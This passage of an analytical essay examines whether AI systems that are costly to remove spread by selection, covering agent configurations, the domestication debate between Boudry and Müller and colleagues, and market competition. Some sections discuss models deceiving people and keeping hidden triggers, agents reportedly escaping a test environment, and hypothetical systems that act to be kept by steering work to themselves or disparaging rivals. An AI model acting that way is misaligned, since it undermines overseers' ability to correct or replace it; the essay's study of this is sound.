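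Businesses can also add a supplier without dropping one they already use. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* finds demand for cheap Chinese models among cost-conscious businesses but no visible fall in OpenAI's or Anthropic's adoption. A firm can send its simplest tasks to a cheap model and keep its existing models for everything else. Anthropic's rise may reflect what businesses are newly buying more than what they are willing to give up.

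A business that "switches" AI suppliers may still pay the old one. In May 2026 Ramp wrote that 43% of Anthropic's customers had "switched from another GenAI vendor", and that 52% of businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic paid both. Given each supplier's share of businesses in April, the 52% figure implies that only about a third of Anthropic's customers did not pay OpenAI. Unless many had left smaller suppliers, some of the 43% must have "switched" without dropping a supplier. *The Great AI Switching*, an individual's dashboard based on Ramp data up to February 2026, counts customers that were "using another AI provider first", whether or not they stopped. It is a weak source, but that definition would explain the discrepancy. Only the businesses that stopped paying their old supplier matter for the argument about removal.

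Shares may become more informative from now on. Growth in the number of businesses paying for AI has slowed sharply, and Kharazian thinks the number is near its ceiling. While many new buyers were arriving, a supplier could gain share without taking customers from a competitor. In a saturated market, a supplier that wants more customers has to get existing buyers to add it or drop a competitor, and each time a buyer drops a supplier, it tests how hard that supplier is to remove.

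### Products and agent configurations

A product can disappear while its customers stay with the supplier. In mid-2025, more companies were cancelling corporate chatbot subscriptions such as ChatGPT while business spending on models through APIs kept rising, according to Kharazian in The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders*. A firm that cancelled its chatbot but connected the same supplier's models to its own software would have dropped a product and probably made the supplier harder to replace.

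Suppliers also close products themselves. On 3 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down Agent Builder, a tool for building agents, on 30 November, giving developers 180 days' notice. OpenAI's *Deprecations* directs them to the company's Agents SDK or ChatGPT Workspace Agents. A developer who follows this advice stays with OpenAI and can keep much of the agent's design.

That design, the agent configuration, is a separate unit made up of the instructions, the list of tools, the memory and the rules for when the agent should ask a person. It can stay in use across several model versions, as a Custom GPT does. In the insurer's case, it would also contain years of small decisions about how to treat odd claims, and the insurer might miss it most.

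How firmly a configuration ties its host to one supplier depends on where its parts run and are stored. In 2026 OpenAI released a test version of an Agents API. OpenAI runs the agent's sessions, condenses long histories so that the model can keep working, and recovers from failures. Developers can run the agent's workspace on OpenAI's machines or their own. An insurer that took the most convenient options would leave its agent's working history with OpenAI. Goyal and Ray's results suggest that this could make it harder to move the agent to another model later.

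Suppliers of other software urge firms to keep this material outside the model. In TechRadar's *Why every enterprise needs an AI model exit strategy*, the chief executive of Autonomize AI, which sells AI tools to healthcare companies, argues that a firm's policies, tests and specialised knowledge should surround the model, so that the firm can change models without losing them. He warns that a model may behave differently after an update. The advice is sensible for the firm, but it mostly shifts the difficulty of removal from the model to the layer around it. That layer now contains everything valuable and connects to everything else, so whoever sells it becomes hard to replace. Ramp's router and Cursor are in a similar position, since each makes models interchangeable by sitting between them and the user.

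Few agents seem to work for long without people so far. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reasons that agents running around the clock would spread AI use evenly over the week. Businesses' AI use instead stays level through the working week and falls sharply at the weekend, as their card spending does. This isn't conclusive, because an agent that sorts claims as they arrive would also be idle on Sundays. But if people still direct most AI work, staff have kept more of their skills than is assumed in the argument, and returning the work to them would be easier.

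### The unit that selection could act on

| Unit | Typical lifetime | What carries over when it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A median of 16 months among dated versions on OpenAI's July 2026 list, and up to 40 months for older ones; often less in ChatGPT | Records, connections, staff habits and most prompts, if the same supplier provides the successor; fine-tuning has to start again |
| Product | Varies widely; 20–45% of consumer subscriptions last a year | The supplier relationship, if the host moves to another of its products; saved work, if the host can export it |
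| Agent configuration | Unknown; can outlast several model versions | Instructions and tool lists, as plain text; memory and session history only if the host holds them |
| Supplier | About 61% of business customers stay a year, if 4% leave each month | The host's own data and some general skill with AI; the host has to rebuild connections |

The sceptics are right about model versions, because a supplier usually withdraws a version from all its customers at once, no matter how hard it would be for them to stop using it.

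Suppliers last longer when they are hard for customers to leave, and a supplier that keeps its versions up to date could hold such customers for many years. But there are only a handful of large suppliers, so one popular release or one dispute with a government can outweigh any steady advantage from being hard to remove, and nobody could tell from the outcome which had mattered. Competition among them might still leave the world with AI that is hard to remove, but this would look more like ordinary market power than selection across a population.

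Agent configurations fit the argument best. Firms have already written large numbers of them, each host decides separately which to keep, engineers copy the files between teams, and a retirement notice doesn't end their use. Some store their history with the supplier and others in plain files, so they also differ in how hard they are to remove. Nobody seems to have measured how long they last. A firm with a few hundred agents could do so by recording which ones it still used after two or three changes of model. It could also check whether those that stored their history with the supplier stayed in use more often than equally useful ones that didn't.

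## Whether deliberate choice by developers and buyers prevents the effect

An agent configuration stays in use because somebody decides to keep it, and it reaches another team because an engineer decides to copy it. Critics of the selection argument rely heavily on this difference from brittle-rooted weeds, which spread against the gardener's wishes. If people choose which AI systems to reproduce, they could choose ones that are easy to remove, much as breeders chose dogs that don't bite.

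### The comparison with domestic animals

In a 2025 article in *Philosophical Studies*, Boudry and Friederich argue that Lewontin's conditions don't by themselves support a forecast, because they don't specify what does the selecting. A hard winter kills some wolves, a breeder kills some dogs, and both populations meet the conditions. They say Hendrycks shows that AI development meets the conditions and then predicts selfish AI, which only blind selection would support. In an appendix, Hendrycks explains that he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but argue that it determines which traits win.

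Their test for domestication is whether people control reproduction. House cats are a borderline case, because most of them choose their own mates. Animals that escape and breed without human control are feral. By this test, AI models are still domestic, since people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

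Selective breeding can make dogs docile or dangerous, depending on what the breeder wants. Breeders made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, partly by killing animals that were aggressive towards people or keeping them from breeding. That is selection in Lewontin's sense, and it produced the opposite of selfishness. Other breeders wanted fighting dogs and got vicious ones. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". An army that selected its AI systems for lethality would control their reproduction completely, but the systems would still be dangerous.

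Boudry and Friederich also consider the objection that selection might be blind because developers don't understand how their models work. They reply that for most of history breeders knew nothing about the molecular basis of inheritance. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when a dormant gene became active again and made a variety of potato poisonous. But Boudry and Friederich don't think such ignorance makes selection blind in the way that favours selfishness.

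### Breeding for intelligence

*Evolvable AI*, a paper by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026), makes a similar distinction for AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. In its "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In its "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. Based on experiments with digital organisms, the three researchers expect cheating, parasitism and deception in the ecosystem scenarios, even among very simple systems.

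They don't regard the breeder scenarios as safe either. Animal breeders selected for traits that left them in control of reproduction, whereas developers select AI for cognitive capacity, which may weaken that control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that thousands of years of breeding made animals more controllable, but that selecting AI for intelligence would make it better at deceiving people and escaping control. It adds that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help to escape it. Antibiotics favour resistant bacteria in the same way.

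The paper also replies directly to Boudry and Friederich. Boudry's blog essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes the main passages. Müller and colleagues object that the comparison with domestication assumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify an openly available model or agent template, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions succeed. They think this resembles ecology more than farming. They add that selection acts at several stages. A developer may select for docility, and a platform may then favour versions that hold users' attention or get past filters. They also write that models already deceive people competently and keep hidden triggers despite ordinary safety measures, so the people doing the selecting can't easily tell which systems are safe.

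### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry replied in a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, published in July 2026. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be very dangerous, but thought Müller and colleagues had overstated how close it was. In *What Does AI Want?*, he calls the letter a condensed version of his essay.

Boudry argues in the essay that many breeders with different tastes are still breeders. Thousands of people, often without much thought, produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds. Because they wanted different things, they bred dogs in many directions, so he thinks a large number of selectors makes it less likely that AI will converge on one selfish type. A platform that favours engaging AI may well harm its users, as tobacco companies did by designing cigarettes to be as appealing and addictive as possible, but he attributes that harm to the pursuit of profit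 and not to blind evolution.

His example for intelligence is the chess computer. After decades of selection for strength, chess programs far outplay the best grandmasters and are no harder to control. He argues that language models have learned from human writing and produce deceptive text when a story requires it. When a model behaves deceptively, its developer retrains it and selects against the behaviour in later releases, so deception makes a model less likely to be selected.

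Boudry also disputes Müller and colleagues' use of the Darwin Gödel Machine as evidence that AI development is moving towards the ecosystem scenario. This system takes an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests that version on coding tasks. The new version may be better at writing further versions. But people chose the coding tasks, and success on them largely determines which agents are used to produce new versions, so Boudry counts the process as domestication.

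Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, note that expert opinion on AI includes the possible collapse of society, and argue that governments should act on the worst outcomes within that range without waiting for certainty. They give two reasons why breeding could go wrong even while people control it. First, evaluation will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that people can judge a complex system only by its observable behaviour, and such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Second, there is a trade-off between how useful a system is and how controllable it is. They add that deception gives an AI leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training, and that an AI with such leverage might acquire the ability to copy itself with heritable variation, which would open the way to the ecosystem scenario. They cite experiments in which AI systems have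 already copied themselves, but acknowledge that this didn't result from evolution.

In his later post, Boudry grants that evaluation will probably be phenotypic and that this carries some risk, but he replies that until genetic engineering, breeders also selected dogs by how they looked and behaved. He also rejects the appeal to precaution because it ignores the benefits people lose when they give up a technology. In his view, opposition to nuclear energy caused tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. One commenter on the post answered with the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. That was an escape from control, but it lasted one weekend, so it doesn't show AI systems reproducing over many generations.

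The four texts mostly argue about whether AI will escape from its breeders. A hard-to-remove system can spread without escaping, while people make every decision about it, so it doesn't fit neatly into either the breeder or the ecosystem scenario. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), another letter to PNAS, argues that the distinction between the two scenarios will be difficult to govern without measurable thresholds. It proposes assessing the agentic system around a model as well as the model itself, and removal cost mostly arises in that surrounding system.

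### Traits that come along with useful ones

In *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin described a kind of selection between deliberate breeding and natural selection, which he called unconscious selection. His example was a man who keeps pointers and breeds from his best dogs. The man has no plan to alter the breed, but if many owners do the same for generations, the breed changes. Darwin also thought that a breeder who selects for one feature will almost certainly alter others unintentionally, because features tend to vary together. He noted, for example, that hairless dogs have imperfect teeth. The poisonous potatoes were a similar accident of breeding.

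Buyers could select for AI systems that are hard to remove without intending to. Rob Brooks explains in *The evolution of AI* (Open Forum, 2026) that some variants perform in ways that make people more likely to reuse, refine or deploy them. A claims manager at an insurer, for example, chooses the system that sorts claims best and never asks for one that is hard to remove. If the best systems also tend to have the most connections and the longest memories, the insurer will still accumulate hard-to-remove systems.

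Suppose a firm scores four systems for usefulness and keeps the two most useful, ignoring removal cost. The scores in this example are invented.

| Usefulness | Removal cost, case A | Removal cost, case B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Average of all four | 3 | 3 |
| Average of the two kept | 4.5 | 1.5 |

In both cases the firm keeps the two most useful systems. In case A, the more useful systems cost more to remove, so the average removal cost rises from 3 to 4.5. In case B, they cost less to remove, so the average falls to 1.5. Whether the firm's choices favour hard-to-remove systems therefore depends on the sign of the correlation between usefulness and removal cost. If the two were unrelated, choosing on usefulness would on average have no effect on removal cost.

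A firm can avoid the outcome in case A by counting removal cost as a drawback. If it subtracts the full removal cost from the usefulness score, the four systems score 4, 4, 3 and 3. It then keeps the two least useful systems, whose removal cost averages 1.5. But if it subtracts only 40% of the removal cost, the scores are 4.6, 5.2, 5.4 and 6, and it keeps the same two systems as a firm that ignored removal cost. So deliberate choice can reverse the effect, but only if buyers give removal cost enough weight. They probably don't, since the executives in the Zapier survey expected switching to be easy and little of the cost exists on the day of purchase.

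Boudry and Friederich think, with good reason, that explanations treating genes as selfish agents are useful mainly when no intelligent agent is doing the selecting. Saying that a cocker spaniel's genes trick people into breeding more spaniels adds nothing, because everybody knows that people like floppy ears. In case A, the firm is selecting for usefulness but nobody is selecting for removal cost, so to explain why removal cost rises, one has to look at the traits that come with usefulness.

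### Culling a system that is expensive to cull

Domestication also depends on the breeder being able to get rid of an animal. A dog's bad temper doesn't usually stop a breeder from having it put down. But the cost of removing an AI system can stop a buyer from getting rid of it. Better judgement when making that decision doesn't help, because keeping an outdated system can be the right choice when replacing it costs enough.

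This supports Müller and colleagues' claim that breeders can lose control by selecting for a trait that is linked to controllability. The system doesn't need to be intelligent, since a simple accounting tool with a proprietary database could have the same effect. But the insurer loses much less control than an owner whose animals have escaped, because it can still refuse to copy the expensive system and insist that the next one keep its records in a plain format. Foresight can therefore prevent the effect when a firm designs, buys or copies a system, but by the time the firm wants to remove the system, doing so is already expensive.

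Like the host, suppliers act as breeders. They decide how an AI system stores its records and what it connects to, and they earn more when customers stay. On Boudry and Friederich's account, the results of domestication depend on what the breeder wants. If the supplier wants customers to find leaving difficult, its control over reproduction will make hard-to-remove systems spread faster. Boudry could fairly answer that this is ordinary business strategy, like the design of cigarettes, and not evidence of blind selection. The distinction still matters for the response, because a customer or regulator can object more easily to a deliberate obstacle than to one that comes with something useful.

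Boudry and Friederich cite aviation in reply to worries about competition, because customers there rewarded safer airlines. Customers could likewise reward AI systems that are easy to remove, but only if they could identify them before buying.

### Whether more useful systems cost more to remove

Nobody seems to have measured both the usefulness and the removal cost of the same set of AI systems. The indirect evidence is mixed.

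Kim's counts of changed code are the best evidence for a positive correlation between usefulness and the difficulty of changing models. When developers changed the model, they added far more code in applications that use tools or look things up in documents than in those that only send prompts. This supports the correlation if systems that do more for their hosts are more useful. But the counts measure how complicated an application is, and a complicated application can be a bad one. Müller and colleagues' trade-off between usefulness and controllability would also imply a positive correlation if it covered ease of removal, but in their reply they assert the trade-off without measuring it.

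Spending on coding tools suggests the opposite, because coding is the use that businesses in Ramp's data spend the most on and also one of the easiest to switch. Chess programs fit this pattern too, since they can become much stronger without becoming harder to replace. But a chess program is a poor guide to a claims system, because it has hardly any connections to other software and no staff who have forgotten how to do the work themselves.

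An OpenAI update to GPT-4o brought an unwanted trait, flattery, along with wanted ones, and the company reversed the update within days. The episode supports both sides, because unconscious selection happened and deliberate selection corrected it. However, users could notice the flattery in a single conversation, and it would be harder to notice that a system is difficult to remove.

Hosts can create the correlation between usefulness and removal cost by building more reports and connections around their better systems. Choosing between five-year-old systems on usefulness would then favour a high removal cost, as in case A. However, most of that cost would not carry over when an engineer copied the system to another office. Selection can accumulate only if usefulness is correlated with the causes of removal cost that are built into a system's design.

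Some of the things that make a system hard to remove also make it useful. A system that handles a whole claim saves more work than one that handles half, but it also leaves staff with less practice. Other causes, such as records that no other software can read, benefit only the supplier. Buyers could refuse these and lose nothing, but they could avoid the first kind only by accepting a less useful system. How far deliberate choice can keep systems easy to remove depends on how much of the difficulty comes from each kind of cause. A firm could estimate this by scoring its own agents on usefulness and difficulty of removal.

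### Systems that act to be kept

The systems discussed so far do not want anything, but a system could also act so that its host keeps it, perhaps by encouraging staff to send it more kinds of work or by playing down a rival's merits. People might select against such behaviour, but an AI that understood their criteria could hide it.

Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI with this understanding would be expected to subvert its own domestication, but they object that it would do so only if it were already selfish. Hendrycks uses selection to explain why AI would become selfish, so the argument risks being circular if it relies on selfish AIs to get past the selectors. For the process to be Darwinian, they write, deception would have to build up over many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, without developers effectively stopping it at any stage. They know of no compelling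 reason to expect this.

Hendrycks's side can reply that selection never explains where a variant first comes from. Mutation produces the first resistant bacterium, and the antibiotic then makes its descendants common. Similarly, training, a prompt or a supplier's design might produce the first AI system that acts to be kept, and hosts' decisions might then spread it. This argument isn't circular, because it starts with one such system and explains why there are many later. It also doesn't require gradual change, since a behaviour that appears all at once can still spread by selection.

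This reply, however, means that selection no longer gives any reason to think that such systems will arise, so the argument needs another reason. The usual one is that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, which Boudry doubts.

His own account of deception suggests another source. If models produce deceptive or pleading text because they are continuing a story, they do so without self-interest. But a host that keeps a system because of its pleading text would do the same whatever produced that text. So the appearance of wanting to stay may be enough for selection to act on.

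Boudry denies that a deployed model's deception affects the model's future. He quotes the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems under pressure to survive. This argument is plausible for model versions but less so for agent configurations, which hosts keep or drop one at a time. An agent's behaviour towards its users could well affect how long its configuration lasts.

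If a system acted with intent, its copies would also resemble it more closely in how hard they are to remove. For example, if a claims system's weights or instructions lead it to seek out new connections, an exact copy will do the same in the next office and become hard to remove there too.

The model with invented removal rates gives a rough idea of how the two would combine. If no system acts to avoid removal, selection has no such behavior to spread. Suppose one system in a hundred does, and hosts remove such systems at the model's lower rate. If hosts fill every vacancy by copying and the copies behave the same way, the share of such systems passes 50% in the 25th year, ignoring chance. If hosts instead buy new systems, one in a hundred of which behaves this way, the share levels off at about 3%.

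Developers can also eliminate the behaviour if they retrain enough of these systems each year, since retraining resets them. Boudry may be right that developers would easily eliminate open deception, because AI companies have strong reasons to look for it. Developers would be less likely to notice a claims system that keeps offering to take over one more report, since that looks like good service and customers might pay extra for it.

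## When market competition removes such systems and when it does not

An insurer that hasn't noticed how hard its claims system is to remove still has to compete with other insurers. If their systems are better, it will pay more wrong claims or employ more people to catch them, and then have to charge more or earn less. Its customers can switch to a cheaper policy without knowing anything about its software, whereas the airline customers in Boudry and Friederich's example had to know which airlines were safer. Competition could therefore limit the spread of hard-to-remove systems even if developers and buyers never think about removal cost.

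### Alchian's argument

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, gave this argument its classic form. He objected to economists' usual assumption that firms choose whatever maximises profit, because firms can't foresee the results of their actions and so can't use profit maximisation as a guide to what to do. He argued that economists can still predict which kinds of firm will do well, because profitable firms survive and unprofitable ones disappear, whatever their reasons for acting as they did.

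Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where cars will still be moving, even though no traveller chose that road for its petrol stations. If the stations moved to another road, the pattern of traffic would change without anyone changing route.

In another of his examples, wages rise and every employer tells a researcher that he hasn't adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour per unit of capital now have relatively lower costs and are more likely to survive, so the average surviving firm uses less labour than before. Likewise, insurers whose AI systems are easy to replace would tend to have newer ones. If newer systems cut costs, these insurers would make up a growing share of the industry, even if every manager in it thought removal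 cost was irrelevant.

Alchian's test for survival is fairly easy to pass, though. A firm needs positive profits, not the highest possible ones, and it has to beat only its actual competitors. As in a race, he wrote, the prize goes to the fastest "even if all the competitors loaf". Survival depends on the firm's overall position, so an insurer that is very good at pricing policies can survive for decades with a poor claims system.

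He also doubted that firms could find the best practice by trial and error. A nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can crawl to the top of the rock it is on, but it might have to climb down first to reach the top of the mound. An insurer considering replacing its claims system is in a similar position, because the change will make its results worse for some weeks before improving them. If the insurer accepts only changes that help at once, it will keep the old system.

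Firms can also copy successful rivals. This spreads good practices without any firm going bankrupt, but imitators may also copy something that makes a system hard to remove.

### How quickly a firm that is behind loses ground

In the mathematical model, lost business stops the trait from spreading only if it offsets the whole gap of 20 percentage points between the two removal rates. For that to happen, a host with a hard-to-remove system would have to shrink by about a fifth a year compared with its rivals, halving its relative size in about three years.

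Ordinary differences in profit remove such systems much more slowly. Suppose two insurers each have $100 million of capital. One earns $10 million a year. The other can't replace an inferior claims system that costs it an extra $1 million a year, so it earns $9 million. If both reinvest all their profits and keep the same rates of return, the second insurer shrinks by less than 1% a year relative to its rival and takes about 76 years to fall to half its rival's size. To shrink by a fifth a year relative to its rival, it would have to lose $12 million a year.

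A gap of the same size can put a company out of business when profits are thin. Suppose a price war cuts each insurer's yearly profit by $9.5 million. The better-equipped insurer still earns $500,000, while the stuck one loses $500,000 and will eventually have to close or find new money. The damage an inferior AI system does therefore depends as much on the profit margin of the company using it as on how bad the system is.

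Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, analyse the argument formally. They distinguish two ways a badly run firm might lose out, either by earning too little to pay for its own growth or by failing to attract investors.

When firms pay for their own growth, Blume and Easley find that under reasonable conditions only profit-maximising firms survive in the long run. But survival depends on the owner's patience as well as the firm's returns. Their criterion is the return on each dollar invested times the owner's discount factor, which measures how much the owner values spending next year compared with spending now. An owner with a discount factor of 0.96 whose firm turns each dollar into $1.05 scores 1.008, while one with a discount factor of 0.90 whose firm turns each dollar into $1.10 scores 0.99. If those numbers stayed the same, the less efficient firm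 would drive out the more efficient one, because its owner reinvests more. A patient owner could keep a stuck insurer growing in the same way.

Outside investors weaken the argument further. Milton Friedman, who gave the best-known version of it after Alchian, wrote that a firm that doesn't behave as profit maximisation requires can last only if it gets resources from outside. Blume and Easley construct examples in which such a firm keeps getting them, because investors who are wrong about which firms will do well don't necessarily go broke and can continue to fund inefficient ones. A firm whose investors are impressed that it uses AI might keep attracting investment even if its AI system is out of date.

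### Why the best practice may not win

In their 1982 evolutionary theory of the firm, Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter modelled industries in which profitable firms expand and unprofitable ones shrink. Unprofitable firms in their models also look for better methods, so a firm that has fallen behind may recover before it fails. This supports the sceptics, because a stuck insurer might replace its claims system once its losses became alarming. However, a failing insurer is also the least able to spend $300,000 on a migration.

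Nelson and Winter, whom Blume and Easley quote, noted that the most profitable practice can change with market conditions. A cheap claims system that makes some mistakes might be better in a quiet year, and a more expensive and accurate one after a bad storm season. If quiet and stormy years alternate, insurers with either system may survive. The firms' own growth can also change which technology is most profitable, because it changes prices. In some of Blume and Easley's examples, the market never stabilizes.

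A later survey, *Recent Evolutionary Theorizing About Economic Change* (Nelson, 1995), describes another doubt that many evolutionary economists share. An industry may have several possible stable outcomes, and early events can affect which one it reaches. The surviving practices may then be good only in comparison with close alternatives. If most insurers happened to build their procedures around one kind of claims system, a better kind might never become established.

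Nelson adds that many of these economists expect industries to keep changing and perhaps never settle. AI looks like such a case, since the leading model changes so often. An insurer whose AI system is worse than its rival's this year may have the better one next year because its supplier released a new model, and competition would have had little time to hurt its business.

### What firm data show

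Large productivity gaps between firms in the same industry suggest that competition does not quickly eliminate poor practices. *Dispersion in Dispersion* cites a study of American manufacturing by the economist Chad Syverson. Within a narrowly defined industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produced on average about four times as much per worker or hour as a plant at the 10th. Some of this gap must come from differences in machinery and products rather than bad practice. The evidence is also old, since the study used census data from 1977. The official American series that tracks such gaps covers manufacturing only from 1987 to 2021, according to the Census Bureau's *Retail Sector Dispersion Statistics on Productivity (DiSP) Released*, so it ends before most firms had used a language model.

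A gap in a single year doesn't show whether the lagging firms are being driven out of the market, but studies of firm growth test this more directly. Secchi (2010), in *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, examined large samples of Italian and French industrial firms. Differences in efficiency mostly led to lasting differences in profit, but growth was at most weakly related to efficiency or profit. An insurer stuck with an inefficient AI system in such an industry would therefore earn less than its rivals year after year without shrinking much, and the system would stay in use.

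Dosi, Moschella and Tamagni, in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth across US and Europe*, found a similarly weak link between productivity and growth in manufacturing in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Changes in a firm's relative efficiency affected its growth more than its level of efficiency did. This suggests that a host would lose more growth while its rivals were pulling ahead than after the gap had stabilised. Because AI is improving so quickly, the rivals of many stuck hosts may still be pulling ahead.

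Selection was somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized firms. If large firms tend to have the systems that are hardest to remove, because more staff and databases depend on them, then competition works least well on those systems. This is a guess, since neither study covered AI or how hard systems are to remove, and findings about manufacturers may not apply to insurers.

Firm closures are too rare to eliminate the gap by themselves. Roughly 8% of American firms with employees close in a typical year, and most of these are small. Even if firms hosting hard-to-remove systems closed twice as often as other firms, the difference would be eight points a year, well short of 20. Many firms also close for reasons unrelated to their software, such as an owner's retirement.

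Faster growth among firms that adopt AI wouldn't show whether competition removes such systems either. Growing firms have more money to spend on AI, so the growth may have come first. Comparing adopters with firms that have no AI measures the benefit of using it, not the harm of being stuck with an outdated system. A more useful study would compare adopters that can easily change systems with similar adopters that can't. No such study appears to have been published, and doing one would require a way to measure removal cost.

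If the pattern in manufacturing carries over to AI, ordinary competition probably slows the spread of hard-to-remove systems without stopping it. Competition matters more when hosts remove these systems almost as often as other systems. If they remove 10% of hard-to-remove systems and 11% of others each year, a stuck host's loss of only about 1% a year relative to its rivals is enough to cancel the advantage of being hard to remove. The insurer with the extra $1 million in costs loses close to that much.

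### Where competition gives no help

#### All the rivals use the same system

If ten insurers run the same outdated claims system and each loses $1 million a year because of it, none falls behind the others. Their customers pay higher premiums or get worse decisions. Alchian wrote that how common a practice becomes depends on how well it survives and how likely someone is to try it. Competition can't replace the claims system, however poor it is, if nobody in the industry tries anything else.

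An insurer that tries something better earns an extra $1 million a year. It can cut its prices to win customers from the other nine, or keep the money. If it behaves like most of the firms in Secchi's data, it will keep most of the money, and the other nine will carry on as before. So competition can do almost nothing to remove a system even when many firms don't yet use it.

#### The host has no rivals

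A tax office with a poor AI system doesn't lose taxpayers to a better tax office. Public agencies depend on other kinds of correction, including elections, audits, courts and new leaders. The Defense Department removed Claude because its leaders ordered it to, and Lewis found that federal agencies were more likely to end when the opposing party took the presidency. But these remedies depend on someone noticing the problem, whereas a firm's losses accumulate even if no one understands them.

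Departments inside a firm are also partly sheltered from market competition. The insurer has one claims department, and customers judge the insurer as a whole. The department's AI system could be the worst in the industry without endangering the company, as long as the other departments make up for it.

#### Suppliers earn more when removal is costly

Competition among insurers may favour systems that are easy to remove, while competition among AI suppliers favours systems that are hard to remove. Suppose rival suppliers offer an equally good claims system for $100,000 a year, and an insurer counts two years of savings when deciding whether to switch. If its current system costs $300,000 to remove, the insurer will switch only if it is paying more than $250,000 a year. If removal costs $50,000, it will switch once it is paying more than $125,000. The supplier of the hard-to-remove system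 can therefore charge an existing customer twice as much.

The extra $125,000 doubles what the supplier can earn from that customer, but it is only about 1% of the profit of an insurer that earns $10 million. The supplier therefore has far more reason to make its system hard to remove than the insurer has to prevent it. Suppliers must win the customer first, and as Klemperer explains, they may return some of the later profit as an early discount. The discount makes the deal fairer to the customer but does not make the system easier to remove.

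### What makes competition stronger

New firms have no old system to remove. A new insurer can buy the best claims system available and, if it is efficient enough, take customers from insurers that can't change. Alchian stressed that the average firm in an industry can change in this way even if no existing firm does. But a new firm's system also becomes harder to remove over time. If half the systems on the market are hard to remove and new firms ignore this when buying, half of these firms will buy one and will be stuck with it some years later. The entry of new firms therefore gets rid of outdated systems more reliably than it makes hard-to-remove systems less common.

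Buyers can make a system easier to remove by demanding portability, for instance through a contract that guarantees them all their records in a plain format. If this cut the insurer's removal cost from $300,000 to $50,000, the insurer could leave an outdated system after three months instead of eighteen, and its supplier could overcharge it by only $25,000 a year instead of $150,000. The best time to ask is before signing, when several suppliers still want the contract, but buyers who expect switching to be easy have little reason to ask.

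Rapidly falling prices increase what a host gains by switching. In the example with fixed removal costs, the gain grew by $200,000 a year. If cheaper rivals doubled that to $400,000 a year, the insurer would replace the system with the $300,000 removal cost after nine months instead of eighteen, and the one with the $50,000 removal cost after six weeks instead of three months. The first still lasts six times as long as the second, so falling prices don't take away its relative advantage.

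Price cuts by competing suppliers make more difference when the cost of removal keeps growing. The insurer whose removal cost began at $50,000 and rose by $190,000 a year stayed with its system for five years. If its gain from leaving grew by $400,000 a year, it would leave in under three months. All this assumes that its own supplier doesn't match the price cuts.

### Internet Explorer

Internet Explorer is a useful test of these conditions because it was so dominant. Microsoft released the browser in 1995 and soon included it with Windows. By common estimates, its share of web use peaked at about 95% around 2003. Microsoft had little to fear from rivals and released no major new version between 2001 and 2006.

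Mozilla released Firefox in 2004, and Google released Chrome in 2008. Chrome overtook Internet Explorer in about 2012, when each had roughly a third of browser use. Microsoft made Edge the main browser in Windows in 2015 and retired Internet Explorer on 15 June 2022. (The last version came out in 2013, not in 2022 as Hendrycks writes; 2022 was when Microsoft stopped supporting it on most Windows computers.) Internet Explorer lost its lead about nine years after its peak and took another ten to disappear.

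Internet Explorer went from about 19 users for every user of another browser to about one for every two, a fall in the ratio of roughly a third a year. That is faster than the fifth a year needed in the mathematical model to cancel a gap of 20 points in removal rates. The browser figures are rough because they come from firms that count website visits in different ways.

But this wasn't the kind of competition that Alchian described. Companies that used Internet Explorer didn't go bankrupt because of it. Their staff, and hundreds of millions of other people, installed a different browser. They didn't have to delete the old one first, so Microsoft's refusal to let them remove it hardly mattered. For most people, Internet Explorer had a low removal cost in the sense that matters here, because replacing it took a few minutes and lost them little more than their bookmarks.

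Some organisations did have a high removal cost because they had built internal programs that worked only in Internet Explorer. They are the closest match to an insurer that has built reports around its claims system, and they kept the browser longest. They still depend on Internet Explorer even though the product has been retired. Edge includes a mode that runs their programs, and Microsoft has said it will support the mode until at least 2029.

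Governments also helped competition. The United States sued Microsoft in 1998 over its conduct in the browser market, and from 2010 an agreement with the European Commission required Microsoft to offer European users a choice of browsers. The effect of these measures is hard to judge because Internet Explorer had been losing users for years before the European one began.

### Which conditions hold for AI in 2026

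| Condition | AI in October 2026 | How well this is known |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals all run the same hard-to-remove system | Unlikely across the economy, possible within an industry | Spending data show suppliers, not systems |
| Hosts have no rivals | True of most public agencies | Well known |
| Suppliers profit from high removal cost | Probably true, though weaker in coding tools | Inferred from economics and a few reports on contracts |
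| New firms start without old systems | True, but their effect on older hosts is unclear | Hardly known |
| Buyers demand portability | Probably uncommon | Indirect evidence from surveys |
| Prices fall fast | Cheap rivals exist for simple tasks | Fairly well known for models, poorly for whole systems |

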